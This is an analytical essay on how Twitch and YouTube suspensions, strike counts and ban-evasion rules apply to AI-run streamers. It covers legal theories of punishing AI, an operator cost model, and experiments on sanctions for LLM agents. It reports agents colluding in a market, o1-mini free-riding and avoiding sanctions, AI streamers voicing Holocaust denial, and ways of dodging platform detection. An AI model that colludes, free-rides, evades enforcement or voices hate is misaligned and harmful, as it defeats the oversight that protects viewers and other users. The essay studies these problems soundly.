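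Twitch has also tested a quiz that shortens some suspensions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a streamer who scores at least 80% becomes eligible for a shorter suspension, which then no longer counts against them. If the account breaks the same policy again during the trial, Twitch restores the old suspension to the account's record. This penalty works even for an AI because it depends on the account's later conduct, regardless of who took the quiz.

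In October 2024, Twitch introduced Enforcement Notes to explain how its existing rules apply to new trends. A note on AI hosts would be an easy way to settle some of the questions above, such as whether a language model counts as an external source.

In February 2026, Twitch made its largest change to the penalties by separating streaming suspensions from chat suspensions. According to Net Influencer's *Twitch Introduces Separate Streaming And Chatting Suspensions Under New Enforcement Framework*, a streaming suspension also disables the chat on the user's own channel, while a chat suspension applies only to other people's channels. Twitch imposes both for more serious violations. Temporary suspensions still last from 24 hours to 30 days.

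Suppose an AI uses one account to speak on its own channel and to type messages there and on other channels. The new penalties would affect it as follows.

| What the AI does | Streaming suspension | Chat suspension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks on its own channel | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Types in its own channel's chat | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Types in other channels' chats | Continues | Stops | Stops |

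Suspending streaming and chat separately makes sense for people. Someone who says something offensive in the ninth hour of a stream may be polite when typing, and someone who insults strangers in other people's chats may behave well on their own channel. But an AI is likely to use the same model and much the same instructions in both places. If it is suspended from streaming because it has started to deny massacres, it can still type the same denials in another channel's chat. A chat suspension leaves a larger gap, because an AI that types a slur in front of fifty people on someone else's channel could still say it aloud to ten thousand on its own.

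The split would still work well if the fault affected only one of the two. For example, an operator might filter typed messages but forget to connect the filter to the voice. Twitch can't see this from outside, so it would be sensible to suspend both functions by default when an AI breaks a serious rule, and to restore one if the operator can show that it runs separately.

It is hard to say which penalty the two 2023 channels would get today. Twitch punishes hateful conduct more severely when, for instance, it is targeted at someone, repeated or threatening. Neither of the known remarks was, so the penalty might be only a streaming suspension. That would have been enough for *Nothing, Forever*, which performed on its own channel and is not known to have chatted on others. It might have left Neuro-sama able to type in other channels' chats.

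A streaming suspension can also be too broad, because it applies to the whole channel. Neuro-sama, Evil and Vedal share one channel, so Twitch would silence all three if Evil broke a rule. A human duo on a shared channel has the same problem, but Vedal could remove Evil that evening and carry on with Neuro-sama, if Twitch accepted that solution.

Guest appearances are less clear. The guidelines prohibit other streamers from featuring "a suspended user" as a guest. If Twitch suspended Neuro-sama's channel, the user could be Vedal, who runs the account, or the AI character that viewers know by name. If it means only Vedal, another streamer could invite the AI as long as Vedal stayed away, which would defeat much of the purpose of the suspension. Spilled.gg's *Twitch introduces new streaming and chat suspensions* noted that it was already uncertain how the ban evasion rules would work under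 the split system, even for people.

Recordings of old streams and clips stay up during a streaming suspension. This helps human streamers who have built up an archive over years. It also lets viewers keep watching an AI that Twitch has just suspended, though Twitch can remove the offending recording separately. Mundia points out that streamers still lose potential revenue while they can't stream.

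Twitch says that only 2% of active users have ever been suspended and that 90% of those have not re-offended. The figures don't separate AI channels from human ones, and there are so few AI channels that they could all re-offend without visibly changing the overall rate.

### Whom viewers blame

Hu and Freeman's study shows how some viewers think about blame when an AI streamer misbehaves. They collected more than 30,000 comments from 331 clips on a Neuro-sama fan channel, posted between January 2023 and April 2025. After dropping comments of ten words or fewer, they sampled equally from the more-liked and less-liked halves of each video's comments, taking a larger share from videos with few comments. Their percentages therefore describe the 1,891 sampled comments and don't estimate what all Neuro-sama fans think. The comments were about clips in general, so they don't show whether viewers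 thought the 2023 suspension was fair.

The 14% of comments about moderation fall into two groups. About 6% of all comments concerned how hard it is to control the AI during a stream, and about 8% concerned how hard it is to prevent bad behaviour in the longer term. Another 7% raised problems with the training data.

Most of the blame in the quoted comments goes to Vedal. One viewer wrote that Vedal "cannot be surprised" when Neuro-sama tries to harm someone, because he had never tried to teach it ethics. Another said that Vedal had trained it on Reddit and Twitch chat and should have expected the result. Hu and Freeman argue that creators get blamed because a program can't take responsibility for the harm it causes. In their most extreme example, a commenter claimed that Vedal received death threats from someone the AI had upset. This is one viewer's report, but it suggests that the operator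 of an AI streamer can face much worse than a suspension.

Viewers blamed Vedal despite doubts about whether he could control the AI. Taken together, their comments come close to a standard of strict liability, as does Twitch's suspension of his channel.

Other viewers partly blamed the audience. One called Neuro-sama "a victim of circumstance" because people had rewarded it for being ruthless. Hu and Freeman describe a feedback loop in which viewers encourage toxic behaviour, the AI produces more of it and the community comes to see it as normal. The loop is plausible, but it is based on viewers' beliefs about how the system learns. Vedal might retrain the model on chat messages, or the messages might influence only the replies that follow them. In the second case, the audience could still provoke bad behaviour on a given night but would not make the model permanently worse.

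Fans also care about how an operator fixes the problem. One fan compared big changes to Neuro-sama's personality to a lobotomy. Hu and Freeman say that creators therefore tend to make small additions, such as a mute control, which leave the underlying problem unfixed. They suggest writing larger improvements into the character's story, for example by having Vedal give the AI ethics lessons on stream. Viewers might enjoy that, but it could also make the fix look more thorough than it is.

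For immediate problems, they propose a "seriousness level" that the creator could raise by speaking to the AI, making it joke less when a conversation turned serious. This is gentler than a mute button and might have helped when Evil was teasing a guest. It would have done little about the Holocaust remark unless someone had raised the level before the AI answered. *Nothing, Forever* had no human co-host to raise it.

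## What a suspension punishes or deters when no human spoke

Twitch suspended Neuro-sama and *Nothing, Forever* for two weeks each. Whether that was too harsh, too lenient or useless depends on what a suspension is for. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) sets out the purposes that criminal law usually recognises. Punishment can make offenders unable to reoffend (incapacitation), deter them from reoffending (specific deterrence) or deter other people who hear about the case (general deterrence). It can also reform offenders, give them what they deserve (retribution) or publicly condemn what they did.

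Punishment, in the strict sense that Abbott and Sarch use, requires an offence against the law and an authority that the legal system has set up. A suspension doesn't meet that definition, because the platform only withholds a service from a customer. But people argue about suspensions in the same terms, and the purposes of punishment apply to them fairly well. When a person speaks on a stream, nearly all of those purposes concern that person. On an AI-operated account, a program produces the words, the operator loses the income and the viewers lose the show, so a suspension can serve one purpose well and another not at all.

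### Stopping the AI and repairing it

Incapacitation works on an AI because it doesn't require the AI to understand anything. Abbott and Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015 the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, which stopped the shopping without anyone having to decide whether a program can be guilty. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy.

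A fixed-term suspension is a clumsy way to incapacitate an AI, though. Suppose an AI that streams around the clock breaks a serious rule once every 500 hours on average. A 14-day suspension removes 336 hours of streaming, so it prevents about two-thirds of one violation. If nobody repairs the AI in that time, it will break the rules as often as before when it returns. Incapacitation is a good reason to take a faulty AI off the air quickly, but it gives a platform no particular reason to choose 14 days.

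A suspension stops only one account, while the same model may be running on hundreds of others. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) discusses a more drastic measure, a "robot death penalty" that shuts down a harmful system for good. Lemley and Casey consider it effective but blunt, because it destroys whatever the system did well along with the fault, and they would use it rarely. Even a permanent ban from Twitch is milder, because the operator keeps the model, the prompt and the avatar, and loses mainly the audience.

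An AI should be easier to reform than a person. An operator can rewrite a prompt, replace a model or add a filter, and the change may take effect the same day. A suspension gives the operator time and a motive to make that change. Lemley and Casey argue that courts should allow time for testing when they order changes to a robot, because code written quickly is often bad. *Nothing, Forever* got into trouble when its staff switched models in a hurry to keep the show running. The need for testing is a reasonable argument for a longer suspension, and it doesn't depend on blame. However, an operator who finishes the repair and the testing on the third day of a 14-day suspension gains nothing from the remaining eleven days.

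### Whether the AI can be deterred

Lemley and Casey argue that a sanction deters a robot only if the robot's code takes the sanction into account. A fine won't change the behaviour of a program whose code gives no weight to money. Similarly, news of a suspension can't affect the output of the language model behind a typical AI streamer unless someone puts that news into the model's input.

Some agents do receive feedback on how their accounts are doing, but they can learn the wrong lesson from it. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to start again, so its algorithm learned that, near the edge, the best way to reach the centre was to leave the circle. An agent that judges its posts by follower count could make a similar mistake. If a suspension attracts press coverage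 and the account returns to a larger audience, the offending post will look like a success.

Abbott and Sarch accept that existing AI probably can't respond to punishment, but they deny that this makes punishing it pointless. Destroying or disabling an AI costs its developers, owners or users money, which gives them a reason to avoid AIs that do serious harm. They also mention the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument about the insanity defence, that punishing people whom no threat could have deterred may still deter sane people who would otherwise hope to pass as insane.

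If Twitch gave AI accounts lighter penalties because nobody meant the words, a human streamer could type a slur, have a synthetic voice read it out and blame the software. Twitch would struggle to prove that a person wrote it. Applying the same penalties to both kinds of account removes the reason to lie about who wrote the slur.

Even so, Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law should not punish AI itself. Convicting an AI could imply that it is an actor equal to a human, perhaps with rights of its own. They think that modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with broader civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. A platform can suspend an account largely without implying that the AI is equal to a human, because the account already belongs to somebody.

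### The retribution gap

Retribution needs someone who deserves the penalty. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that robots would increasingly cause harm for which no such person exists. When people suffer a moral harm, they look for a culprit, so they will want to blame the robot or the humans behind it. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. The desire to punish then has no proper target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

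Neither strict liability nor an insurance fund closes this gap, because each settles only who pays.

Danaher cites psychological research to support the claim that people look for a culprit. They readily see an agent behind events, and they punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. People choosing a punishment, including many who say they favour deterrence, mainly consider how blameworthy the offender was.

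The claim that the humans are blameless is easier to doubt when an AI runs the account. Danaher was thinking of manufacturers and large teams of programmers, none of whom controls the finished robot. The operator of an AI streamer is often one person who picked the character and put it in front of the public. Under Danaher's standard, people are to blame for recklessness or gross negligence but not for ordinary carelessness. N3on plausibly meets that standard if an AI was running his stream, because he joked that viewers might get him jailed and said he was going to bed. Vedal probably doesn't, because he had people monitoring his stream.

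Even a reckless operator bears less blame than the gravity of the harm seems to call for, which Danaher describes as attenuated blame. A viewer who hears an AI praise a massacre wants someone to answer for the hatred, but the operator may only have failed to supervise a machine. A platform can at least describe the operator's conduct accurately, by stating in its notice that they let an AI broadcast Holocaust denial rather than treating them as a Holocaust denier.

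One way to close the gap would be to blame the machine. Danaher reports studies showing that people do assign responsibility to robots, though partly for odd reasons. In a 2006 study, people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people blamed robots less when they looked less human. A company could exploit these habits by designing robots that draw blame away from itself. AI VTubers would suit this purpose because they already have faces, names and personalities. In the viewer comments that Hu and Freeman quoted, though, most of the blame went to Vedal.

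Another way is to make someone responsible in advance, as armies do with commanders. Danaher thinks this could work but gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for war crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Platforms have a mild version of command responsibility, because operators accept responsibility for an account when they open it. The rule is much easier to defend on a platform than in a criminal court, because suspending an operator's channel for two weeks is at worst a modest injustice, while executing a man for crimes he didn't know about is appalling.

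### What the suspension does for those insulted

In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) begins with the victim. Suppose a car injures a pedestrian, a charity immediately pays all the costs, and the driver walks away and perhaps never thinks about it again. The pedestrian may be better off than after a long lawsuit and still feel that something is missing. Mulligan calls this satisfaction, which restores the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer and in the eyes of others. On this view, there is a reason to punish a robot through a formal process if doing so helps the people it harmed, and it hardly matters whether the robot deserves it.

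The psychological research that Mulligan cites is less encouraging about revenge in general. Revenge can prolong people's anger by keeping them thinking about the offence. One study found that revenge was satisfying when the wrongdoers suffered and recognised that it was because of what they had done. A robot can't offer that recognition in a way that people would value, so Mulligan proposes that an authority or the public provide it.

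Lemley and Casey compare punishing a robot for its own sake to kicking a puppy that can't understand why someone is hurting it. They accept that a person harmed by the robot may feel better, but they consider the practice wasteful and would rather direct the impulse to punish elsewhere.

Twitch's suspension of Neuro-sama was a poor test of Mulligan's idea, because Twitch never publicly said which words had broken its rules. A Jewish viewer who had heard the AI doubt the Holocaust could see that the channel was gone but could only guess why. If the remark was the reason, saying so publicly in one sentence would probably have given that viewer more recognition than a suspension one week longer. Other operators would also have learned what to guard against. Platforms that want to protect the privacy of the people they penalise can name the channel and the rule without naming the person who runs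 the channel.

A penalty that satisfies victims can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Mulligan compares this to laws that let the state seize property used in a crime from an owner who knew nothing about it. Suspending an AI channel may cost a hired artist or moderator some income, and it deprives fans of the show even if none of them baited the AI.

### Intent and the length of a suspension

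The streamer Asmongold thinks a suspension of more than a day or two is overkill when nobody intended the offence. This is hard to fault as a view about what operators deserve. An operator whose AI unexpectedly says something vile usually deserves less punishment than a person who says it on purpose, and most people who believe in retribution think it wrong to punish anyone more than they deserve, even if the extra punishment would do some good.

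But if the aim is to make operators take care, intent matters much less. A platform that wants operators to pay for filters and testing has to penalise the accidents these prevent. The prospect of losing two weeks' income can deter even an operator with no hateful intentions. The suspension needs to be long enough to make precautions worth paying for, and a simple model can be used to estimate how long that might be.

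### A model of the operator's choice

Suppose an operator spends *c* dollars a year on safeguards. The chance that the AI commits a serious violation during the year is *p(c)*, which falls as spending rises. The platform catches a violation with probability *d*, and the resulting sanction costs the operator *S*. An operator who cares only about money chooses *c* to make this total as small as possible:

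c + p(c) × d × S

The first term is the cost of the safeguards, which is certain, and the second is the expected cost of the sanction. Spending more on safeguards is worthwhile as long as each additional dollar reduces the expected cost of the sanction by more than a dollar.

A channel that earns $500 a day would lose $7,000 in a 14-day suspension and $1,000 in a two-day suspension. The table compares this channel with a disposable account that its operator can replace for one dollar. It assumes that the platform catches half of all violations. The safeguard prices and violation probabilities are invented, but they are the same for each account.

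| Safeguards | Yearly price | Chance of a violation | Total cost, 14 days (S = $7,000) | Total cost, 2 days (S = $1,000) | Total cost, disposable account (S = $1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 60% | $2,100 | $300 | $0.30 |
| Filter | $300 | 30% | $1,350 | $450 | $300.15 |
| Filter and paid monitor | $1,500 | 10% | $1,850 | $1,550 | $1,500.05 |

Facing a 14-day suspension, the operator buys the filter because it costs $300 and reduces the expected sanction by $1,050. The operator doesn't hire the monitor, who would cost another $1,200 and reduce the expected sanction by only $700. The operator would hire the monitor if the suspension lasted 30 days or if the platform caught nine violations in ten.

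With these numbers, the filter pays for itself only if the suspension lasts more than four days, so under Asmongold's two-day limit, the cheapest choice is to buy nothing. If the filter cost $100, two days would be enough. His limit could therefore work where good safeguards are nearly free, but it gives operators little reason to buy expensive ones.

Suspending the disposable account deters almost nothing. The AI is just as likely to break a rule and be caught, but the operator has only a dollar to lose. Even if the platform caught every violation, safeguards that worked perfectly would save the operator only 60 cents. The expected sanction can't exceed *S*, so this operator will never spend more than a dollar on safeguards. A longer suspension doesn't help either, because the operator can simply abandon the account.

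This limit also undermines the economist Gary Becker's advice, which Lemley and Casey discuss, to raise the penalty when offenders are less likely to be caught, so that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty still equals the harm. A platform that catches one violation in ten would make the penalty ten times the harm, but it can't take away more than the account is worth to its owner. Lemley and Casey think Becker's approach suits robots particularly well, since people are unlikely to pity the few that receive a very harsh penalty. But on a streaming platform a human operator bears the loss, so the penalty is still unfair to the few who are caught.

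Lemley and Casey foresee a similar problem in court. As AIs become easier to make, more of them will be "judgment-proof", meaning they have nothing worth taking, and courts will want to look past the owner to the manufacturer. A platform usually has no contract with the model provider that would let it do the same. It could instead make accounts more expensive to replace, for example by requiring a deposit that the operator loses after a serious violation.

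### What the model leaves out

Besides their price, safeguards can cost a channel some of its income. The channel in the example earns $182,500 a year, so a filter that makes the show dull enough to lose 1% of its income costs another $1,825. That loss alone is more than the $1,050 the filter saves in expected sanctions. Such a loss is realistic, since many people watched Neuro-sama to see it go off script. A platform that ignores this lost income will overestimate how much its suspensions deter.

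The real cost of a suspension is also uncertain. Some subscribers may keep paying during a short absence, and publicity may bring in new viewers, so the operator might lose less than $7,000. But others may cancel and never return. A suspension can also deter a hobbyist who earns nothing from a channel but would hate to lose it.

The model also depends on operators knowing their own risks. The makers of *Nothing, Forever* thought their moderation tools were working, so a larger penalty would have helped only if it had led them to test those tools. Their show also got into trouble within weeks of the widely reported suspension of Neuro-sama. That is only one case, but it suggests that general deterrence can fail when other operators hear about a penalty and assume they have already dealt with the problem.

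An operator can also reduce the expected sanction by lowering *d* instead of *p*. Deleting recordings, or instructing the AI to avoid words that the platform's software detects, may be easier than stopping it from insulting people. Raising the penalty also strengthens the incentive to evade detection in these ways, so a platform needs to treat concealment as a separate violation.

A suspension can deter fans who bait the AI for fun, because they lose the show if they go too far. But it encourages viewers who want the channel gone to bait the AI, and a longer suspension rewards them more.

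### Evidence from people

In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the length of the suspension. That may not be true of people. Lemley and Casey cite Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's 2017 review of research on criminal deterrence, which found limited evidence that crime responds to the severity of punishment. If operators behave like other people, longer suspensions may deter less than the model predicts. But running a channel is more like running a business than most crimes are, so operators may calculate more carefully than the people in that research.

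YouTube's and Twitch's own figures look much more favourable. Both companies report that at least nine in ten penalised users did not reoffend, but neither compares them with similar rule-breakers who weren't penalised. The figures also don't separate the effect of threatening a further penalty from the effect of explaining the first one. The explanation alone could help an AI's operator avoid another violation, even if the operator isn't afraid of losing the channel.

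Laboratory experiments show more clearly how people respond to sanctions, though in a much simpler setting. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing and still taking a share. People typically start by contributing a lot and then contribute less as the game goes on.

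A 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let players choose between a group in which members could punish or reward each other and a group in which they couldn't. Many players avoided the group with sanctions at first, but by the final rounds about 93% had joined it. Players contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20, and they used punishment more often than reward. This suggests that people respond to sanctions and may come to prefer them. But others in the same game penalised the players soon after each choice, and the players could easily guess why. An operator who receives an unexplained suspension two weeks after a remark would find it much harder to learn from it.

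### Experiments on language-model agents

Researchers have recently run similar experiments in which language models make the decisions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether sanctions could stop AI agents from colluding. Two simulated companies, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. This is a Cournot market, in which companies choose quantities and the price falls as total production rises. The companies can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product.

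Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a condition for deterrence that resembles the operator's calculation. The chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost must at least equal the extra profit from colluding. They compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each, using various pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first set didn't prohibit collusion, and the second put a written ban in the prompt. Under the third, software monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Each round, the agents received a notice about their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

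Severe collusion among the models occurred in 50% of the runs without rules but in only 5.6% of those with a sanctions system of monitoring, penalties and notices. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. A written ban on collusion alone brought no reliable improvement.

The penalties themselves may not have made the difference. The agents under sanctions also got new feedback every round, including advice on how to recover, while the written ban was a fixed text. An experiment could separate the two effects by sending the same notices without fines. The agents had also been set up to maximise profit, which a fine directly reduces. An AI streamer has that goal only if its operator provides it.

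*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's public goods game for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, each token an agent contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, so it gained about 15 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. In the group with sanctions, each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so six punishment tokens would have been enough to make contributing nothing unprofitable.

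The experiment defined free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o, never did this, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so 69% of the time. It chose the group with sanctions in only 28% of cases. In one explanation for contributing nothing in the group without sanctions, it wrote that nothing there enforced cooperation. But another reasoning model, o3-mini on its medium setting, always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, though it contributed only about 11 tokens.

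This experiment shows more about whether models will use sanctions than about whether sanctions change their behaviour. The human players had punished each other 1.66 times for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. The conventional models cooperated with hardly any punishment, so the threat of it may have had little effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the tests in early 2025, on models that are now old, and could afford only a single run for two of them. The o1-mini result still points to a risk for platforms. An agent that can choose where to post and aims to reach as many people as possible may favour the places with the weakest enforcement.

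### Putting the threat in the prompt

In both experiments, the model's input included information about possible sanctions when it made its next decision. The model behind a suspended AI streamer normally receives no such information. Its operator could add Twitch's notice to the persona prompt, along with a warning that another violation would end the channel. The AI might then behave better, but this would not necessarily show that the threat had deterred it.

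A useful test would keep the rule the same and vary only the penalty. Some copies of the AI would get a prompt that forbids Holocaust denial under penalty of a one-minute mute, while for other copies the penalty would be a permanent ban. If both groups broke the rule equally often, the prompt would have worked as an instruction, and the size of the penalty would have added nothing. If the group threatened with a ban broke it less often, a deployed AI could be deterred in a limited sense, at least while the warning remained in its input.

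Even then, deterrence would depend on the operator's warning, which viewers can contradict. A viewer might type that Twitch had abolished the rule, or that the stream was only a private test. A human streamer with a channel to lose would want to check, but a language model that can't look up the rule has only the text it is given, and it may or may not give the operator's warning more weight than the viewer's message. A test for deterrence should therefore include viewers who falsely claim that the penalty doesn't apply.

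The operator also has to decide to add the warning, but it costs almost nothing, so it is one of the few safeguards that might be worthwhile even for the account worth a dollar. The written ban failed in the Cournot market, which is a reason not to expect much from a warning. But those agents could profit by ignoring the ban, whereas most AI streamers gain nothing from denying a massacre, so a warning might work better on them.

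## Counting strikes and enforcing bans against software

Platforms set the severity of a penalty largely by counting an account's earlier violations. This works reasonably well when each account belongs to one person who streams for a few hours a day. But an AI can stream without a break and run on many accounts at once, and after a ban its operator can bring it back under a new name without changing its instructions.

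### How YouTube and Twitch count

YouTube usually gives a warning before the first strike, so it normally takes four violations to reach the three strikes in 90 days that can end a channel. If the operator completes a training course after the first warning and the AI then breaks a different policy, the channel gets another warning instead of a strike. This is sensible for a person who learns the rules one at a time, but an operator whose AI lacks a filter could get two warnings for that single fault if the AI insults a religious group in May and recommends a dangerous stunt in June. YouTube can limit this by refusing training to repeat offenders.

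YouTube also sets scheduled videos to private during a penalty, and the owner has to reschedule them afterwards. This interrupts a channel that has queued a month of automated uploads, although an agent could reschedule them in seconds. Because the penalty period starts only when someone acknowledges the penalty, an abandoned channel should stay frozen unless an agent with access to the account acknowledges it.

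How long a violation stays on a Twitch account depends on its severity. Engadget's *Twitch community guideline violations will now disappear from accounts* gives cheating in an online game as an example of a violation that expires after 90 days. According to Amazon Ads, the worst violations never expire.

Twitch used to keep violations on record permanently. PC Gamer quotes Twitch as admitting that this "disproportionately impacted longtime streamers", whose minor violations added up over the years. Letting violations expire solves that problem for a person with a ten-year career, but it does much less for an AI that streams continuously, because in 90 days the AI streams about as many hours as a person streaming 20 hours a week does in two years.

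### The exposure problem

Suppose that a person and an AI each break a rule once per 500 hours on air, on average, and that the platform catches every violation. Over 90 days, a person who streams 20 hours a week is on air for about 257 hours, so the expected number of violations is about 0.5. An AI that never stops is on air for 2,160 hours, and the expected number is about 4.3. If violations are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of exactly *k* violations when the expected number is *λ* is:

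P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The chance of three or more violations is 1 minus the chances of zero, one and two. That comes to about 1.5% for the person and 80% for the AI.

YouTube's temporary penalties stop a channel from posting for part of this time, but they don't help the AI much. After a first strike, the one-week and two-week freezes leave 69 of the next 90 days in which the channel can earn two more strikes. The chance of this is about 6% for the person and 84% for the AI.

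The AI's operator can fairly object that the AI was no worse per hour than the person. If nine people split the AI's hours equally, audiences would hear the same number of offensive remarks, but the chance that any of the nine reached three violations would be only 11%. The AI is much more likely to lose its channel because one account holder filled all the hours.

On the other hand, the AI's audience suffered about eight times as many violations as the person's, and the operator chose the hours. Licensing authorities similarly count penalty points per driver, not per mile, so a taxi driver has to be more careful on each trip than someone who only drives to the shops. The operator could reduce the risk to the person's level by cutting the stream to 20 hours a week or by improving the AI until it broke a rule only once per 4,200 hours. Shavell wanted strict liability to create this incentive,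 and a platform would weaken it by counting strikes per hour on air.

A strike count is a good basis for stopping an AI from broadcasting because it reflects how much harm the channel does. It is weaker evidence that the AI or its operator is unusually bad, though many people will infer that from a permanent ban.

### Rates, audiences and points

A platform could instead measure violations per hour, or account for audience size. The table compares three channels that each break a rule once per 500 hours.

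| Channel | Violations expected in 90 days | Violations per 1,000 hours | Times a viewer hears one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 20 hours a week, 1,000 viewers | 0.5 | 2 | 514 |
| AI, nonstop, 1,000 viewers | 4.3 | 2 | 4,320 |
| AI, nonstop, 20 viewers | 4.3 | 2 | 86 |

The two AIs get the same number of strikes, although one does fifty times as much harm as the other if harm depends on audience size. Measured by violations per hour, all three channels look the same. Dividing violations by total viewing time would be worse still, because the AI with 20 viewers would look fifty times as bad as the one with 1,000.

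Operators could also manipulate an hourly rate. If an AI talked to viewers for twelve hours a day, its operator could halve its rate by having it read old poems aloud for the other twelve, even though viewers would hear just as many insults. Rates are also unreliable when there are few violations. One violation in 257 hours is consistent with a true rate from one per 46 hours to one per 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval). Four violations in 2,160 hours narrow the range to between one per 210 hours and one per 2,000. A platform therefore learns more about an AI that streams constantly than about a person, which partly justifies acting on the AI's record sooner.

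Weighting violations by severity prevents an AI from losing its channel over many trivial ones. But it doesn't remove the exposure problem, because serious violations also count for longer. Suppose serious violations occur only once per 5,000 hours but stay on the record for two years. Ignoring time lost to suspensions, the chance of three or more in that period is about 1% for the person and 68% for the AI.

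A sensible compromise would be to use severity-weighted strike counts for temporary suspensions, and to compare an AI's hourly strike rate with that of human channels before banning it permanently. The platform would have to exclude hours of padding, such as the overnight poems, when calculating the AI's rate.

### One fault, many violations

The calculations so far assume that violations are independent, but an AI's violations often have a common cause. If a filter stops working at midnight, the AI may break the same rule repeatedly before anyone notices.

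Suppose such a fault occurs once per 2,500 hours and causes five violations in one night, so the average is still one violation per 500 hours. If the platform counts all five, one bad night is enough for three strikes, and the chance of having one within 90 days is 58% for the AI and 10% for the person. Clustering has lowered the AI's chance of reaching three strikes and raised the person's. If the platform counts each bad night only once, the AI's chance falls to 6%.

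The number of violations in a night also depends on how fast the platform acts. An AI that Twitch stops after ten minutes may have one violation, while the same AI left running might have thirty by morning. Counting all thirty would partly penalise the operator for the platform's delay.

It would be fairer to give one strike for everything a fault causes before the operator receives a notice, and to count each later violation separately. The strike could still count for more if thousands of people heard the remarks. But an operator could attribute every violation to the single fault that language models sometimes say terrible things. The platform should therefore combine violations only if they share a specific cause, such as a filter that was off between midnight and six.

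Twitch gives longer suspensions for repeat violations in the same category. This partly suits AI-run accounts, because a second hateful remark after a suspension suggests that nobody has fixed the fault. But Twitch categorizes violations by the rule broken rather than the cause, so a missing filter could lead to hateful conduct one week and harassment the next, and the two would look like separate problems.

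### Account, operator, persona or model

Counting strikes by account gives operators an easy way around the exposure problem. If an operator splits a nonstop stream among nine accounts, each account's chance of reaching three violations falls to 1.3%, even though the same AI streams for the same total hours. X bars a similar practice, the use of multiple automated accounts for "duplicative or substantially similar use cases". It allows related accounts that do different jobs, such as one for each city that the Hubble Space Telescope passes over, so the woman in Cork could probably run a second weather poet for Galway.

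Attaching strikes to the model would be unfair, because thousands of operators may use the same one, and a few reckless operators could get everyone else's accounts removed. But a platform that knew which model each account used could treat a cluster of violations as a warning sign. If forty unrelated channels started breaking the same rule in the week a provider updated the model they all used, the update would be the likely cause.

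Attaching strikes to the persona has more appeal because fans follow the character, but an operator can evade them by changing the name and avatar in an afternoon. A stranger could also build a copy of Neuro-sama with open-source software and earn strikes for the original. China's draft rules on virtual humans come close to persona-based strikes by requiring providers to deregister a character when the risk is serious.

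The operator is usually the best party to hold responsible, because it can change the prompt, filter and posting hours on every account. But if strikes were counted by operator, a company with fifty harmless weather accounts would have the occasional mistakes of all fifty on one record. It would be better to give each strike to the account, extend a suspension to the operator's other accounts only if they share the faulty setup, and carry the record over to any new account the operator opens.

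Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will eventually have to identify AI agents themselves as well as the people behind them. In their terms, "thin" identity ties an AI's actions to a human, while "thick" identity distinguishes agents from one another by their goals. To show why thick identity matters, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy when either gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so a court would have to punish both.

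For a typical AI streamer, thin identity is enough, because a suspension works mainly through the operator. The twins are more relevant to an agent that pursues one goal through several accounts. If Moore's agent had been running ten X accounts to reach as many people as possible, banning one might hardly have affected its plans. A penalty would have to apply to every account serving that goal.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. A fine would reduce the AIs' ability to pursue their goals, and investigators could trace any action to the owners. They argue that too few people would set up A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them. An A-corp seems far too elaborate for a channel that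 recites poems, but it might suit an agent that earns and spends its own money.

### How software evades a ban

Twitch prohibits suspended users from using "other accounts or identities" to get around a suspension. An operator who reopens a banned AI streamer under a new name breaks this rule, even if the AI now behaves perfectly, because the suspension applies to the operator. Twitch also prohibits channels that merely rebroadcast a suspended user's content.

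Human streamers who try to evade a ban still have the same face and voice, so viewers soon recognise them. An operator can change an AI's face and voice and keep everything else, including the fault that led to the ban. But an operator who wants the old audience back has to let fans recognise the character, and then Twitch can recognise it too. Evasion is therefore easiest for spam accounts with no audience to win back and hardest for stars like Neuro-sama. People already create disposable accounts on Twitch, which reports that most users who choose names offensive enough for an immediate ban create many such accounts.

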